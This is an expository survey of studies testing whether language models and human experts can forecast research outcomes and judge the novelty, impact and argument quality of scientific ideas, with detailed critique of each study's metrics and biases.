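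*Proof of Time*, a benchmark for judgements of scientific ideas, tests how well a model given only evidence from before a certain date can forecast citations, peer-review awards, shifts in researchers' agendas, and benchmark records. All of these are proxy outcomes that can be checked later.

### Which of two methods will work better

Whether a method works is the easiest of these to test, because published papers already contain thousands of results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that the same AI paper had compared, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. They removed the results from the descriptions and asked a language model which method did better on more of the paper's benchmarks. The model was GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs and able to search for papers from before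 June 2024. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one method published after that date, so the model couldn't have read the answer.

The system picked the winner in 77% of the test pairs. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 51.9% with the same search tool, and o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored about the same. Wen and colleagues call this performance no better than random guessing.

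That description depends on how they scored the answers. Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so Wen and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and gave credit only if the model chose the winner both times. Under this rule, guessing at random each time scores 25%, making consistent choices unrelated to the results scores 50%, and always picking the first option scores 0. A model that scores 52% could therefore have some skill. If it changed its answer on a fifth of the pairs when the order was reversed, for example, it was right on 65% of the rest.

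Wen and colleagues also gave 45 of the pairs to 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP). Five researchers judged each pair, and their majority verdict was right on 22 pairs (48.9%). The system was right on 29 (64.4%), under a stricter rule, since the researchers saw each pair only once. But the lead is only seven pairs, and each researcher spent about nine minutes on a judgement. Counting only the best researcher on each topic raises the human score to 27 pairs. That score slightly overstates the researchers' accuracy, because Wen and colleagues used the same pairs to identify the best researchers.

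A paper's authors usually report that their own method won, so a model could do well just by recognising which method is the authors' own. Wen and colleagues looked for such shortcuts. Their system's accuracy hardly changed when the older method had won, or when they added the names of famous laboratories to the losing description. They also had a language model suggest other possible shortcuts, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system scored 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut led to the winner and 68.5% on pairs where it didn't. It probably relies on some surface features, but it still does fairly well when they don't point to the winner.

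The cleanest test used 33 unpublished ideas about how to prompt language models. The system predicted whether each idea would beat its baseline, the existing method it would replace. It got 21 right (63.6%), but with so few ideas, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 47% to 78%.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar main result with a much smaller model. They took their pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 10,600 of them. Under the same both-orders rule, the model scored 77.1% on 869 new pairs, up from 20.1% before training. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without training on the task.

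This wasn't strictly forecasting, because Mule and colleagues divided the methods from each period between the training and test sets, so the model had learned from results as recent as the ones it had to predict. They also tried 705 pairs from outside NLP, all based on papers from 2024 or later. The fine-tuned model scored 45.7% on these, and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Lower scores were to be expected from both because these pairs included near-ties, which the main test left out, but the fine-tuned model also lost its whole lead. However, a variant of it scored 67.5% on another unfamiliar set of pairs, which Wen and colleagues had collected.

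Some variants wrote out their reasoning before choosing. One stopped producing coherent reasoning partway through training and still scored 72.7%. Another scored 71.4%, but its reasoning was often reduced to brief remarks, such as a claim that one method was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. A funder might find such verdicts useful, but an author would probably gain nothing by revising a proposal in response to the reasons given for them.

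### Why a checkable outcome can still defeat a judge

These outcomes are about as easy to check as research results get, since anyone with the code and enough computing power can run both methods and compare the scores. Yet both the untrained models and the experts did badly.

The likely reason is that a forecast can be checked only against later results. A judge can correct the sample size in the fractions proposal by thinking carefully, because the draft already contains everything needed. A forecast depends on facts that aren't in the draft, so the judge has to rely on knowledge of how similar ideas turned out. Published papers are a poor source of that knowledge because methods that fail seldom get papers of their own.

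If this is right, experience should help a judge more than extra reasoning does. Wen and colleagues found something like this when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 in two ways. The model scored 77% when trained on outcomes alone, and 48% when trained on its own written reasoning, keeping only reasoning that had led to the right answer.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, compared reasoning with experience more directly and without fine-tuning. They gave Claude Opus 5 descriptions of possible changes to an AI system, such as a different training method, and had it predict how much each would help. In some runs the prompt also contained records of earlier experiments on the same system. Averaged over five systems, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the changes was 0.51 without the records and 0.77 with them.

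On one of these systems, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65. Adding the records at low effort increased it to 0.89. They also tested 13 models on this system, and the weakest with the records did better than the strongest without them.

Records of past changes can still mislead if they are used without considering what a new change would replace. Wang and colleagues also tried a simple statistical method that looks up the most similar past changes. It predicted that a variant of Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model during training, would improve a small language model called Nanochat, because similar changes had improved other models. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant worsened its score by 0.036. Claude Opus 5 had predicted, without seeing any records, that the variant would worsen the score by 0.035,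 presumably because it understood what the change would replace.

Checkability therefore helps a judge indirectly, by letting people collect outcomes that the judge can learn from. Collecting them can take a lot of computing. The experiments that Wang and colleagues drew on took about 172,000 hours on H100 processors, which AI companies use to train large models.

### What newer models can predict without training

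The poor scores of untrained models in 2025 are no longer a good guide to current models. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on 269 changes to small machine-learning programs. Language models had proposed the changes, half meant to improve the program's score and half meant to worsen it while still looking reasonable. Each tested model saw the task, the current code and score, and the exact code change, then estimated the new score.

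Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the right direction for 82% of the changes, and the least accurate model, Kimi K3, for 69%. Always predicting a worse score would have been right at most about 57% of the time, so even Kimi K3 had some skill. These figures aren't comparable with the 77% in the earlier studies, because the question and the scoring differ. The task is also easier in one respect, because the predictor can read the code, which gives much more information than a summary of an idea.

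The models were less good at predicting how large a change's effect would be. Opus 5.5's predictions shared 49% of their variance with the outcomes, and Kimi K3's only 13%. Nobody knows how high a perfect predictor would have scored, because Bansal and colleagues ran each change once and a second run might have given a somewhat different result.

They also report that every model underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two units, where a unit is the typical spread of outcomes on that task, Opus 5.5 had predicted an improvement of about 1.2. This isn't necessarily a fault, because an unsure forecaster should make predictions that are less extreme than the most extreme results. Comparing each prediction with the average result that followed is more informative. The published figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of one unit, the actual improvement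 averaged about 0.8, so its predictions were slightly too extreme.

Predictions in the natural sciences have been much less accurate. Scale Labs' *SciPredict* contains 405 questions about the results of experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, all from studies published after March 2025. Models answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. Those models were older than Opus 5.5, so current ones may do better. Every question had a definite answer already found in a laboratory, but even specialists found the answers hard to predict.

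### When researchers carried out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well people can predict the quality of a finished study. They paid researchers to carry out 43 ideas for prompting language models that expert reviewers had already scored as written proposals. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24.

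Each of 43 researchers chose preferred topics and received one idea at random from those topics. They spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and a four-page paper. They could change details such as the datasets but not the proposed method. A panel of 58 reviewers then scored the papers from 1 to 10 without knowing which ideas came from AI.

| Score | Human ideas: before | After | Change | AI ideas: before | After | Change |
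|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. The AI ideas also ended up lower on all four, but that difference could be due to chance. It is statistically significant on most of the scores if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, and on none of them if each idea counts once. Counting ideas is the better method because reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about AI ideas. The experiment therefore shows that the first reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but not that the AI ideas were worse.

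The first reviewers had often assumed that the ideas would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". The second panel could see whether the experiments had succeeded, and also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs that few people had considered earlier. Some of the AI ideas had been attractive partly because they were impractical. Six AI ideas called for human raters, whom the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out these six didn't change the conclusion.

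The first scores also poorly predicted which projects within each group would turn out well. The correlation between overall scores before and after the experiments was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. With so few ideas and noise in both sets of scores, the true correlation could still be moderately positive, but these results give little evidence that experts can pick out the best projects from written descriptions.

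A machine judge that agreed perfectly with the first panel would have made the same mistakes, ranking the AI ideas above the human ones and, within each group, predicting the second panel's scores no better than the experts did.

(The 33 unpublished ideas that Wen and colleagues used came from the same collection. Their system's 63.6% was for predicting whether a method would beat its baseline, which is only one of the things that the second panel considered.)

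### Citations as a training signal

It is too expensive to pay 43 researchers every time someone wants to train a judge. Citation counts are nearly free, and they exist for millions of papers. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define the potential impact of a paper p as the total number of citations one would expect it to collect over time:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

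Here cₜ(p) is the number of new citations in year t, and E is the expected value. Nobody can observe the whole sum, so they used the citations papers had received so far.

The dataset contained about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had clearly more citations than the other. This matching matters because older papers have had longer to collect citations, and some fields cite more than others. A language model read the two titles and abstracts, reasoned about them, and picked the paper it predicted would have more citations. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

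Training raised the score of the best model, a version of Qwen3-30B, from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs, again under the both-orders rule. The smallest model went from 5.3% to 61.9%. Its score before training was far below the 25% that coin-flipping would give, which suggests that it had mostly chosen by position. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without training on the task, about 11 pairs in 1,000 behind the best trained model. Memory may have contributed to GPT-5.4's score, since training on much of the recent literature also exposes a model to which papers people cite.

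What the judge had learned carried over to other tests:

- On papers from 2025, after the training period, training raised the larger Qwen3 model's accuracy from 71.7% to 83.1%.
- A version of that model trained only on computer science improved from 64.4% to 70.9% on physics.
- The full version improved from 76.8% to 88.5% at predicting which of two conference submissions had received better review scores.
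- Gains of 8 to 12 percentage points remained when both papers in a pair involved the same professor, or when both were on closely similar topics.

The improvement on review scores is the most interesting of these results because the training data contained none. Reviewers and people who cite papers must share some preferences that a model can detect in an abstract. These could be preferences for good research, or for fashionable topics or confident writing. Comparing papers on similar topics makes broad fashion a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

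Tong and colleagues then used one of their trained judges to train an idea generator. The generator reads a paper and proposes several follow-up projects. The judge compares every pair, and each proposal's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. After this training, a panel of three other language models preferred the generator's ideas to those of the original version 81.5% of the time.

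But the figure was already 73.0% when an untrained judge supplied the rewards, so most of the improvement over an even split didn't require learning from citations. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the 81.5% measures only how other models judged them. The AI ideas that Si and colleagues tested had also looked better than their rivals before anyone carried them out.

### What citations leave out

Tong and colleagues appeal to Hume's view that the joint verdict of qualified judges can provide a standard of taste, and treat long-run citations as such a verdict. The comparison is loose, because Hume's judges must be practised, perceptive and free of prejudice, while anyone who publishes a paper can add to a citation count. Researchers also cite work because it supplies a dataset, because a referee asked for it, or because others cite it.

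Another problem, which Tong and colleagues acknowledge, is that some important papers collect few citations at first and become influential much later. A judge trained on early citation counts will learn to rank these papers below ones that were popular immediately. The test on papers from 2025 doesn't resolve this problem, because the researchers counted citations when those papers were still new.

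It is also doubtful that the judge assesses ideas at all. It is given the abstracts of finished papers, which usually include results. An abstract for the fractions trial would include whether the app had beaten the workbook, which a funder doesn't know when the proposal arrives. A high score on such pairs shows that a model can predict which completed work will attract attention, but picking out promising proposals may be much harder.

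Finally, matching papers by field removes some unfairness, but it also removes any information about which field matters more. A judge trained this way might help to choose between two trials of apps that teach fractions, but its training provides no information about whether to prefer either trial to a survey of coastal erosion.

### Matching ideas to later papers

An idea that nobody has carried out has no citations, so *HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) looks for later papers that resemble the idea and uses their success as a measure of its quality.

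Jiang set a cut-off of June 2023 and had Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available language model, produce 200 ideas on ten topics in AI. For half of them the model could look up papers from before the cut-off, and for the other half it had only the name of a topic. Jiang then compared the text of each idea with the titles and abstracts of 27,589 papers from the next 30 months. A program converts each text into a list of numbers that reflects its content, and a pair counts as a match if the similarity between the two lists is at least 0.96, where 1 means identical. Each matching paper gets an impact score of

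impact = 0.6 × c + 0.4 × v.

Here c is the paper's citation count on a scale from 0 to 1, with the most-cited paper in the pool at 1, and v is 1 if the paper appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. The idea receives the score of its best match, or zero if it has no match.

The ideas produced with access to earlier papers had much higher later-impact scores, averaging 0.297 compared with 0.119 for the others. But a machine judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the two groups almost the same average rating for overall quality, 7.44 and 7.40 on a scale from 1 to 10. Among the 100 ideas produced with access to papers, the correlation between the judge's novelty ratings and the later-impact scores was −0.29. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel.

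The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Among the other 100 ideas, the correlation was only −0.14, which could easily be due to chance. Qwen3-32B is also a modest model, and Jiang tested no other judge, so the result is little evidence about stronger ones.

The impact score is also questionable. The median score in the better group was 0.403. A paper at a leading conference gets 0.4 before its citations are counted, so the typical idea's score almost certainly came from the conference and hardly at all from citations. The score mainly measures whether an idea resembles some paper at a leading conference, and an idea in a crowded area has more such papers to resemble.

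Using text similarity to score impact causes another problem. Research areas change gradually, so an idea that repeats a 2022 paper will also resemble papers from 2024. It would deserve a low novelty rating but could still get a high impact score, so even a judge that rates novelty perfectly can be expected to show some negative correlation between the two. Finding out whether machine judges rate novelty well requires a separate comparison with expert opinion. The results also depend on the similarity threshold for a match. The better group's average was 1.1 times the other's at a threshold of 0.93 and 3.8 times at 0.965.

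Llama-3.3-70B's training data runs to December 2023, six months after the cut-off, so it could have included some of the papers that the model is credited with anticipating. One of Jiang's leading examples of a successful idea matched IP-Adapter, a paper with 1,397 citations that appeared in August 2023. This overlap makes the scores a poor measure of foresight, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two groups of ideas, because both came from the same model.

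In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to decide whether an idea matches a later paper. Their benchmark covers 52 topics, and a system can submit up to five ideas each time. Models from the Qwen2.5 family scored higher than GPT-4.1, but their forecasts were also broader, according to a separate assessment made without knowledge of the outcomes. A forecast that researchers will improve the reasoning of language models, for example, is so broad that it is almost certain to come true, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to work on. Li and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the Qwen2.5 models' advantage came from breadth.

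Jiang accepts that his method favours ideas close to what other people published, but thinks having an objective measure justifies this bias. The bias is a serious problem if the aim is to find valuable work. When several groups publish an idea within 30 months, the field would probably have reached it without the original proposer. An idea that nobody pursues scores zero whether it was worthless or important and neglected, a distinction funders would especially want to make.

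## Novelty and scientific interest tested against expert opinion

A reviewer who calls the fractions proposal unoriginal may mean that somebody has already run the trial, which anyone can check by searching the literature. The reviewer may instead mean that the trial differs from earlier ones only in ways that don't matter, which is a judgement that a literature search can't settle.

Suppose five earlier trials compared an app with a workbook, and all tested pupils on the last day of teaching. The new trial would test its pupils again a year later. A judge that searches well will find the five trials and see that none had a later test, but it may wrongly dismiss that test as a detail, when teachers care mostly about what pupils remember. A judge with better taste but a worse search might miss a sixth trial that had a later test, and so praise the idea as new.

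Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, describe a real case of the first mistake. A language model judged an idea that combined two concepts to be novel, and the paper's reviewers had thought so too. The researchers then showed the model papers that presented each concept separately. None of this contradicted the idea's novelty, but the model now dismissed it as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". It was right that both ingredients existed. By the reviewers' standard, it was wrong about whether combining them was interesting. In another case the model first recognised an idea as a collection of known components, then called it novel relative to the papers provided. (Both come from ten cases chosen because the extra papers had made a correct verdict wrong, so they don't show how common either mistake is.)

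Some systems try to measure the two parts separately and add them up. *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for machine-generated research ideas, calculates

novelty = 0.7 × s + 0.3 × j,

where s is high if the idea's text differs from that of related papers, and j is a language model's own estimate. Similarity gets more weight because it is more objective. But it is only a rough guide to whether an idea has been tried, since a proposal for a trial with a test a year later would read almost exactly like the five earlier ones.

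### Scientists rate hypotheses about their own research

The largest comparison between machine judges and experts is by Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted the puzzle behind each paper and some background, leaving out the authors' own hypotheses, and 26 models then proposed hypotheses. The preprints' authors rated five of these hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

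The survey defined novel hypotheses as "new, unseen, and interesting" relative to the background, so the ratings combine newness and interest. In one practice question, the background was that pupils in urban high schools do worse in science than suburban pupils, and that class size, which researchers had studied thoroughly, doesn't fully explain why. One hypothesis blamed large classes, and anyone can confirm that it isn't novel by rereading the background. The other was that the density of information in cities trains the brain to respond fast and weakens slow reasoning. This idea is certainly absent from the background, but scientists could easily disagree about whether it is interesting or just far-fetched.

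Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and the web-searching o4-mini Deep Research rated the same hypotheses by the same criteria. None of the three models' ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any of the three qualities. All three models date from 2025 and were well behind the strongest models of 2026, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Noise in the human ratings also limits the correlation. Only one scientist rated each hypothesis, so we can't calculate that limit directly. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.41 between human reviewers in similar work. If these ratings were that noisy, even a perfect judge would be expected to reach only about 0.64, which is still well above what the judges achieved.

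Some of the noise probably comes from the authors' relationship to the ideas. They were rating competitors to their own hypotheses and knew that a machine had written them. They tended to rate hypotheses that resembled their own as more feasible and probable, but less novel. The lower novelty ratings are understandable, since someone who has spent two years testing an idea may no longer see it as new, but a judge given only the puzzle can't predict this pattern.

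### What happens when scores bunch together

The judges gave nearly every hypothesis a score in the upper middle of the scale, whereas the scientists marked weak ones harshly. Bao and colleagues told the judges to give clearly poor hypotheses a 1 and clearly excellent ones a 9. This increased the standard deviation of the scores by only 0.33 points.

The judges had to give whole-number scores, so bunching produced many ties. With decimals, a judge could score every hypothesis between 6 and 7 and still rank them perfectly. To see the effect, Bao and colleagues took 5,000 pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently and checked whether each judge gave the higher score to the one the scientist preferred. They also asked the judges to compare the pairs directly, and tested several reward models trained on human preferences. Random guessing would be right half the time.

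| Method | Feasibility | Probability | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges, single scores | 36–41% | 43–55% | 30–43% |
| The same judges, direct comparison | 56–59% | 60–61% | 53–61% |
| Three leading reward models | 50–53% | 51–55% | 47–51% |
| Model trained on biologists' ratings | 62% | 67% | 69% |
| Model trained on social scientists' ratings | 62% | 67% | 64% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's 30% score counts ties as mistakes, so it doesn't mean that the model ranked hypotheses backwards. If it tied on 45% of the pairs, for example, it would have been right on about 55% of the rest. Direct comparison removes the ties and raises the scores, but the judges' answers changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two hypotheses or asked which was worse instead of which was better.

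The judges did best on probability, but they were scored against the scientists' opinions, not experimental results, so their score doesn't show that they can tell which hypotheses are true.

The model judges also rated machine hypotheses as more novel than human ones. On 5,000 of the puzzles, DeepSeek R1 gave the machine hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the scientists' own 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Ratings of feasibility and probability did not differ significantly. Bao and colleagues treat the gap in novelty as a bias. It may be one, but the scientists didn't rate their own hypotheses, so there are no human ratings for comparison. The prompt for generating hypotheses had told the models to be creative and to propose untested ideas. The background also came from the introductions to the scientists' papers, which lead up to their hypotheses and may make them look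 predictable. Si and colleagues' expert reviewers also found AI ideas more novel than human ones, at least until other researchers had carried them out.

### Training a judge on scientists' preferences

The last two rows of the table are versions of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, which Bao and colleagues trained on the survey. The model gives each hypothesis a score, and training reduces the quantity

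loss = −log σ(Δ − λm)

for each pair. Here Δ is how far the model scores the scientist's preferred hypothesis above the other, m is the difference between the scientist's two ratings, λ sets how much that difference matters, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when Δ is well above λm. The model therefore learns to separate an 8 from a 2 by more than a 6 from a 5.

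Bao and colleagues calculate that training improved on the best existing systems by an average of 14 percentage points, but this figure excludes results from comparing pairs directly. In biology, o4-mini Deep Research averaged 60% over the three qualities with that method, compared with 66% for the trained model. The trained model also had an advantage because its prompt included the author's own hypotheses. It could have learned that authors see less novelty in ideas like their own, which would help it predict their ratings without making it a better judge of novelty.

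The paper also notes that the trained models beat human reviewers, who agreed 61% of the time about which of two conference papers was better. But those reviewers were different people judging different work, and their rate of agreement doesn't limit how well a model can do.

Still, training raised accuracy on novelty more than on the other two qualities. Scientists' novelty ratings must therefore follow patterns that a model can learn from examples, even though nobody has managed to write them down as instructions.

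Novelty was only weakly related to whether scientists wanted to pursue a hypothesis. Each additional point in the rating for probability was associated with a 0.31-point increase in willingness, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 0.12 for novelty. Scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue the machine-generated hypotheses, though they rated them no lower on the other questions. The scores of a judge trained to predict willingness would therefore partly reflect scientists' caution and careers.

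### A benchmark where no model recognised an unoriginal idea

In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) tested models on ideas from papers submitted in 2022 and 2023 to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. They kept 1,381 ideas on which the reviewers had largely agreed, and gave each a novelty score from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative and novel"). Seven models read each of 277 test ideas with the titles and abstracts of an average of about 25 related papers, then gave a score and explained it.

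None of the models identified any of the 15 ideas with a score of 1. They mostly answered 3 or 4. The best model, GPT-5, had a macro-F1 (the average of its F1 for each of the five scores) of 17.2 out of 100. Its average error was 0.93 points, which Schopf and Färber find somewhat reassuring, but giving every idea a 3 would have produced a smaller average error of 0.86.

The explanations were much better than the scores. GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new, and they included almost nothing invented. The model seems to compare papers with earlier work correctly but still reach the wrong verdict. These percentages are generous, though, because they are based on how many of the model's points the reviewers' comments support. Repeating a point can therefore raise them, and the models wrote long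 lists. The models had also been given the related papers, so they had little searching to do.

The labels may partly explain the failure to give a 1. Reviewers had rated "novelty and significance" together on the conference's scales. Schopf and Färber averaged these ratings, divided the results into five bands, and attached new descriptions. A score of 1 meant that all aspects of an idea existed in earlier work. Few conference papers are that unoriginal, so a model that took the description literally would seldom give a 1.

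### Single scores and side-by-side comparison

Direct comparison helped the judges in Bao and colleagues' experiment, but Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that it can also strengthen a judge's apparent preference for machine work. They reconstructed 1,434 research questions from 746 computer science papers, and had six models read the earlier papers behind each question and propose five questions of their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored the questions for non-obviousness, first one at a time and then side by side.

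Both judges preferred the best of GPT-5.5's five questions to the human one in 27.2% of cases when they scored each question separately, and in 49.1% when they compared the questions side by side. The share of cases where at least one judge preferred the human question hardly changed (from 13.7% to 14.1%), so nearly all the ties that were broken were resolved in favour of GPT-5.5's question.

Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred a GPT-5.5 question in 79.3% of the side-by-side comparisons, but each comparison had five GPT-5.5 questions and one from a human. A judge choosing at random would pick a GPT-5.5 question 83% of the time, so Gemini's choices could have been close to random.

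Sinhahajari and colleagues also had two experts compare 50 pairs of questions, each with one human question and the best of GPT-5.5's five. The experts did not know which was which. One found the human question less obvious in 78% of pairs and the other in 56%. Of the model judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the machine question in 82% of pairs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 52%. If the judges' own scores determined which of the five was best, as elsewhere in the study, that selection produced some of their preference for the machine questions.

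The experts agreed with each other on 60% of the pairs, compared with about 49% expected by chance given their overall preferences. The judges agreed with the experts only two to four percentage points more often than chance. The evidence that these experts leaned towards the human questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that anyone, human or machine, could reliably pick the less obvious question in a given pair.

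The experts complained that many machine questions were narrow and stayed too close to one source paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the questions for narrowness, from 0 for broad to 3 for narrow. The human questions averaged 0.47, while the broadest of GPT-5.5's five averaged 1.35. Counting only the broadest of five should have favoured the machine, so this gap is better evidence of a real difference than the non-obviousness scores are. The result also suggests that a judge can recognise a fault when asked about it specifically but overlook it when asked about novelty in general.

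The human questions had slightly higher text similarity to the background papers than the machine questions did, so a score that rewards dissimilarity would have favoured the machine questions even though they were narrower.

### How much depends on the wording

Sternlicht and colleagues tested six judges on ideas from ICLR 2026. The novel ideas came from accepted papers in the top tenth of their area whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. The less novel ideas came either from rejected papers in the bottom tenth or from Claude Sonnet 4.5, given only the name of a research area.

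In one prompt, the judge read that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and had to identify the novel one. In another, it had to say which idea was novel, with no mention of reviewers. On pairs that included machine ideas, leaving out the reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. If two verdicts on a pair differ, at least one must be wrong, whatever the right answer is. Some of the changes may have been from a verdict to a tie, which also counted as wrong. GPT-5.4 may have been better at predicting what reviewers would say than at applying the word "novel" itself.

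When people had written both ideas, GPT-5.4 lost only about 7 points from the same change, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 21. A developer who tested the two judges on human papers would therefore have wrongly picked GPT-5.4 as the steadier judge of machine ideas.

More searching and reasoning helped little. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with no limit on web searches, reached a macro-F1 of 0.78 on single ideas, 11 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6, and cost ten times as much.

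### Why the studies disagree

Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 0.89, against GPT-5's 17.2 out of 100, but it is a newer model and its task was far easier, with two possible answers instead of five and ideas from opposite extremes. Its score stayed between 0.85 and 0.93 when Sternlicht and colleagues changed the prompt, the format or the amount of reasoning. The novel papers also had high overall ratings, so a judge could do well by recognising good papers, or the style of machine ideas, without assessing novelty. A computer science professor who judged 30 of the pairs blind preferred the human idea every time, including in 25 pairs that Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong.

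The scorer in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* also did better than Bao and colleagues' judges. On 98 ideas about language processing, half written by people, its agreement with experts was comparable to the 0.42 that other researchers found between a model and human reviewers. But the paper compared the scorer with an aggregate of several experts' ratings, which is less noisy than the single author's rating that Bao and colleagues used.

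The results on direct comparison conflict less than they seem to. Bao and colleagues paired machine hypotheses with each other, so a general preference for machine work couldn't affect the result, and removing ties revealed whatever skill the judges had. Sinhahajari and colleagues compared machine questions with human ones, so removing ties increased the influence of any preference for machine work and of the machine's four extra attempts.

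## The quality of philosophical and political arguments

A judge of novelty can at least consult earlier papers. But when a referee says that the fractions proposal's argument for its own importance is bad, the only evidence is that argument and what careful readers think of it.

### Valid, sound, relevant and persuasive

"Weak" can mean several things. Suppose the draft argues as follows:

1. Every pupil who falls behind in fractions later struggles with algebra.
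2. Many pupils fall behind in fractions.
3. Therefore many pupils will later struggle with algebra.

This argument is logically valid (a different sense of the word from the validity of a score), because its conclusion has to be true if its premises are. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. This one probably isn't sound, since some pupils surely catch up. It is relevant to the case for the trial only if the app might help such pupils. It is persuasive if it moves the panel, though a story about one unhappy pupil might move them more.

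None of these properties is the same as overall quality. "The trial matters, therefore the trial matters" is valid, and it is sound if the trial does matter, but it gives nobody a reason to fund anything. "Four similar apps helped pupils, so this one probably will" is a much better argument, even though it is invalid because the fifth app could fail.

Programs can check logical validity. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype AI system for philosophy. It records each argument's premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, and it runs formalised arguments through the proof checker Lean. A successful check would show that the third line above follows from the first two, but not that every pupil who falls behind struggles later, or that the formal version means the same as the English one.

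### Early attempts to rate arguments

Wachsmuth and colleagues published an influential list of the qualities of a good argument in 2017. It has three branches:

| Branch | Main question | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Do the premises justify the conclusion? | Premises worth believing, relevant to the conclusion, and sufficient for it |
| Rhetorical | Does the argument persuade its audience? | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate language, good order |
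| Dialectical | Does it help to resolve a disagreement? | An audience that accepts its use, a contribution to agreement, enough rebuttal of counterarguments |

A full assessment takes 15 ratings, one for each branch, each part and the argument's overall quality. The list includes persuasiveness as part of an argument's quality. This criterion suits a debating contest, but a bad philosophical argument can persuade nearly everyone who reads it quickly.

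The first large datasets mostly measured how convincing people found an argument. In 2016, Habernal and Gurevych published 16,000 pairs of arguments from the web, and five crowd workers chose the more convincing argument in each pair. In 2019, Toledo and colleagues published 14,000 pairs, each judged by at least 15 raters. Arguments in datasets from that period were often only a sentence or two long, so they contained little reasoning to assess.

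Wachsmuth and colleagues had experts rate 320 arguments on all 15 qualities, using a three-point scale. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024), Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues had students and two early language models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, rate the same arguments. The models rated consistently and agreed moderately well with the experts on most qualities, but the wording of the instructions mattered a lot. GPT-3.5 gave mostly medium ratings when prompted with the experts' definitions, and more high ratings when prompted with simplified definitions.

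The human ratings in this comparison look more consistent than they should. Wachsmuth and colleagues chose their three experts from a pool of seven for how well they agreed in a pilot study. When more than three students rated an argument, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept the three sets of ratings that agreed best. A funder who hired ordinary referees would have to deal with the disagreement that these choices removed.

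### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

A more recent project starts from a thesis about what people can judge. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, are interested in what they call conceptual questions, such as whether people have free will. Nobody has access to the right answer to such a question, and there is no accepted method for finding it, but people can make progress by considering arguments. Their thesis has two parts:

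1. People can evaluate arguments about conceptual questions.
   - (a) This is easier than evaluating the conclusions.
   - (b) It is easier still when the argument comes with its context, such as the replies people have already made.
   - (c) It is sometimes easier to judge one aspect of an argument at a time.
2. Evaluating arguments helps people to reach conclusions.

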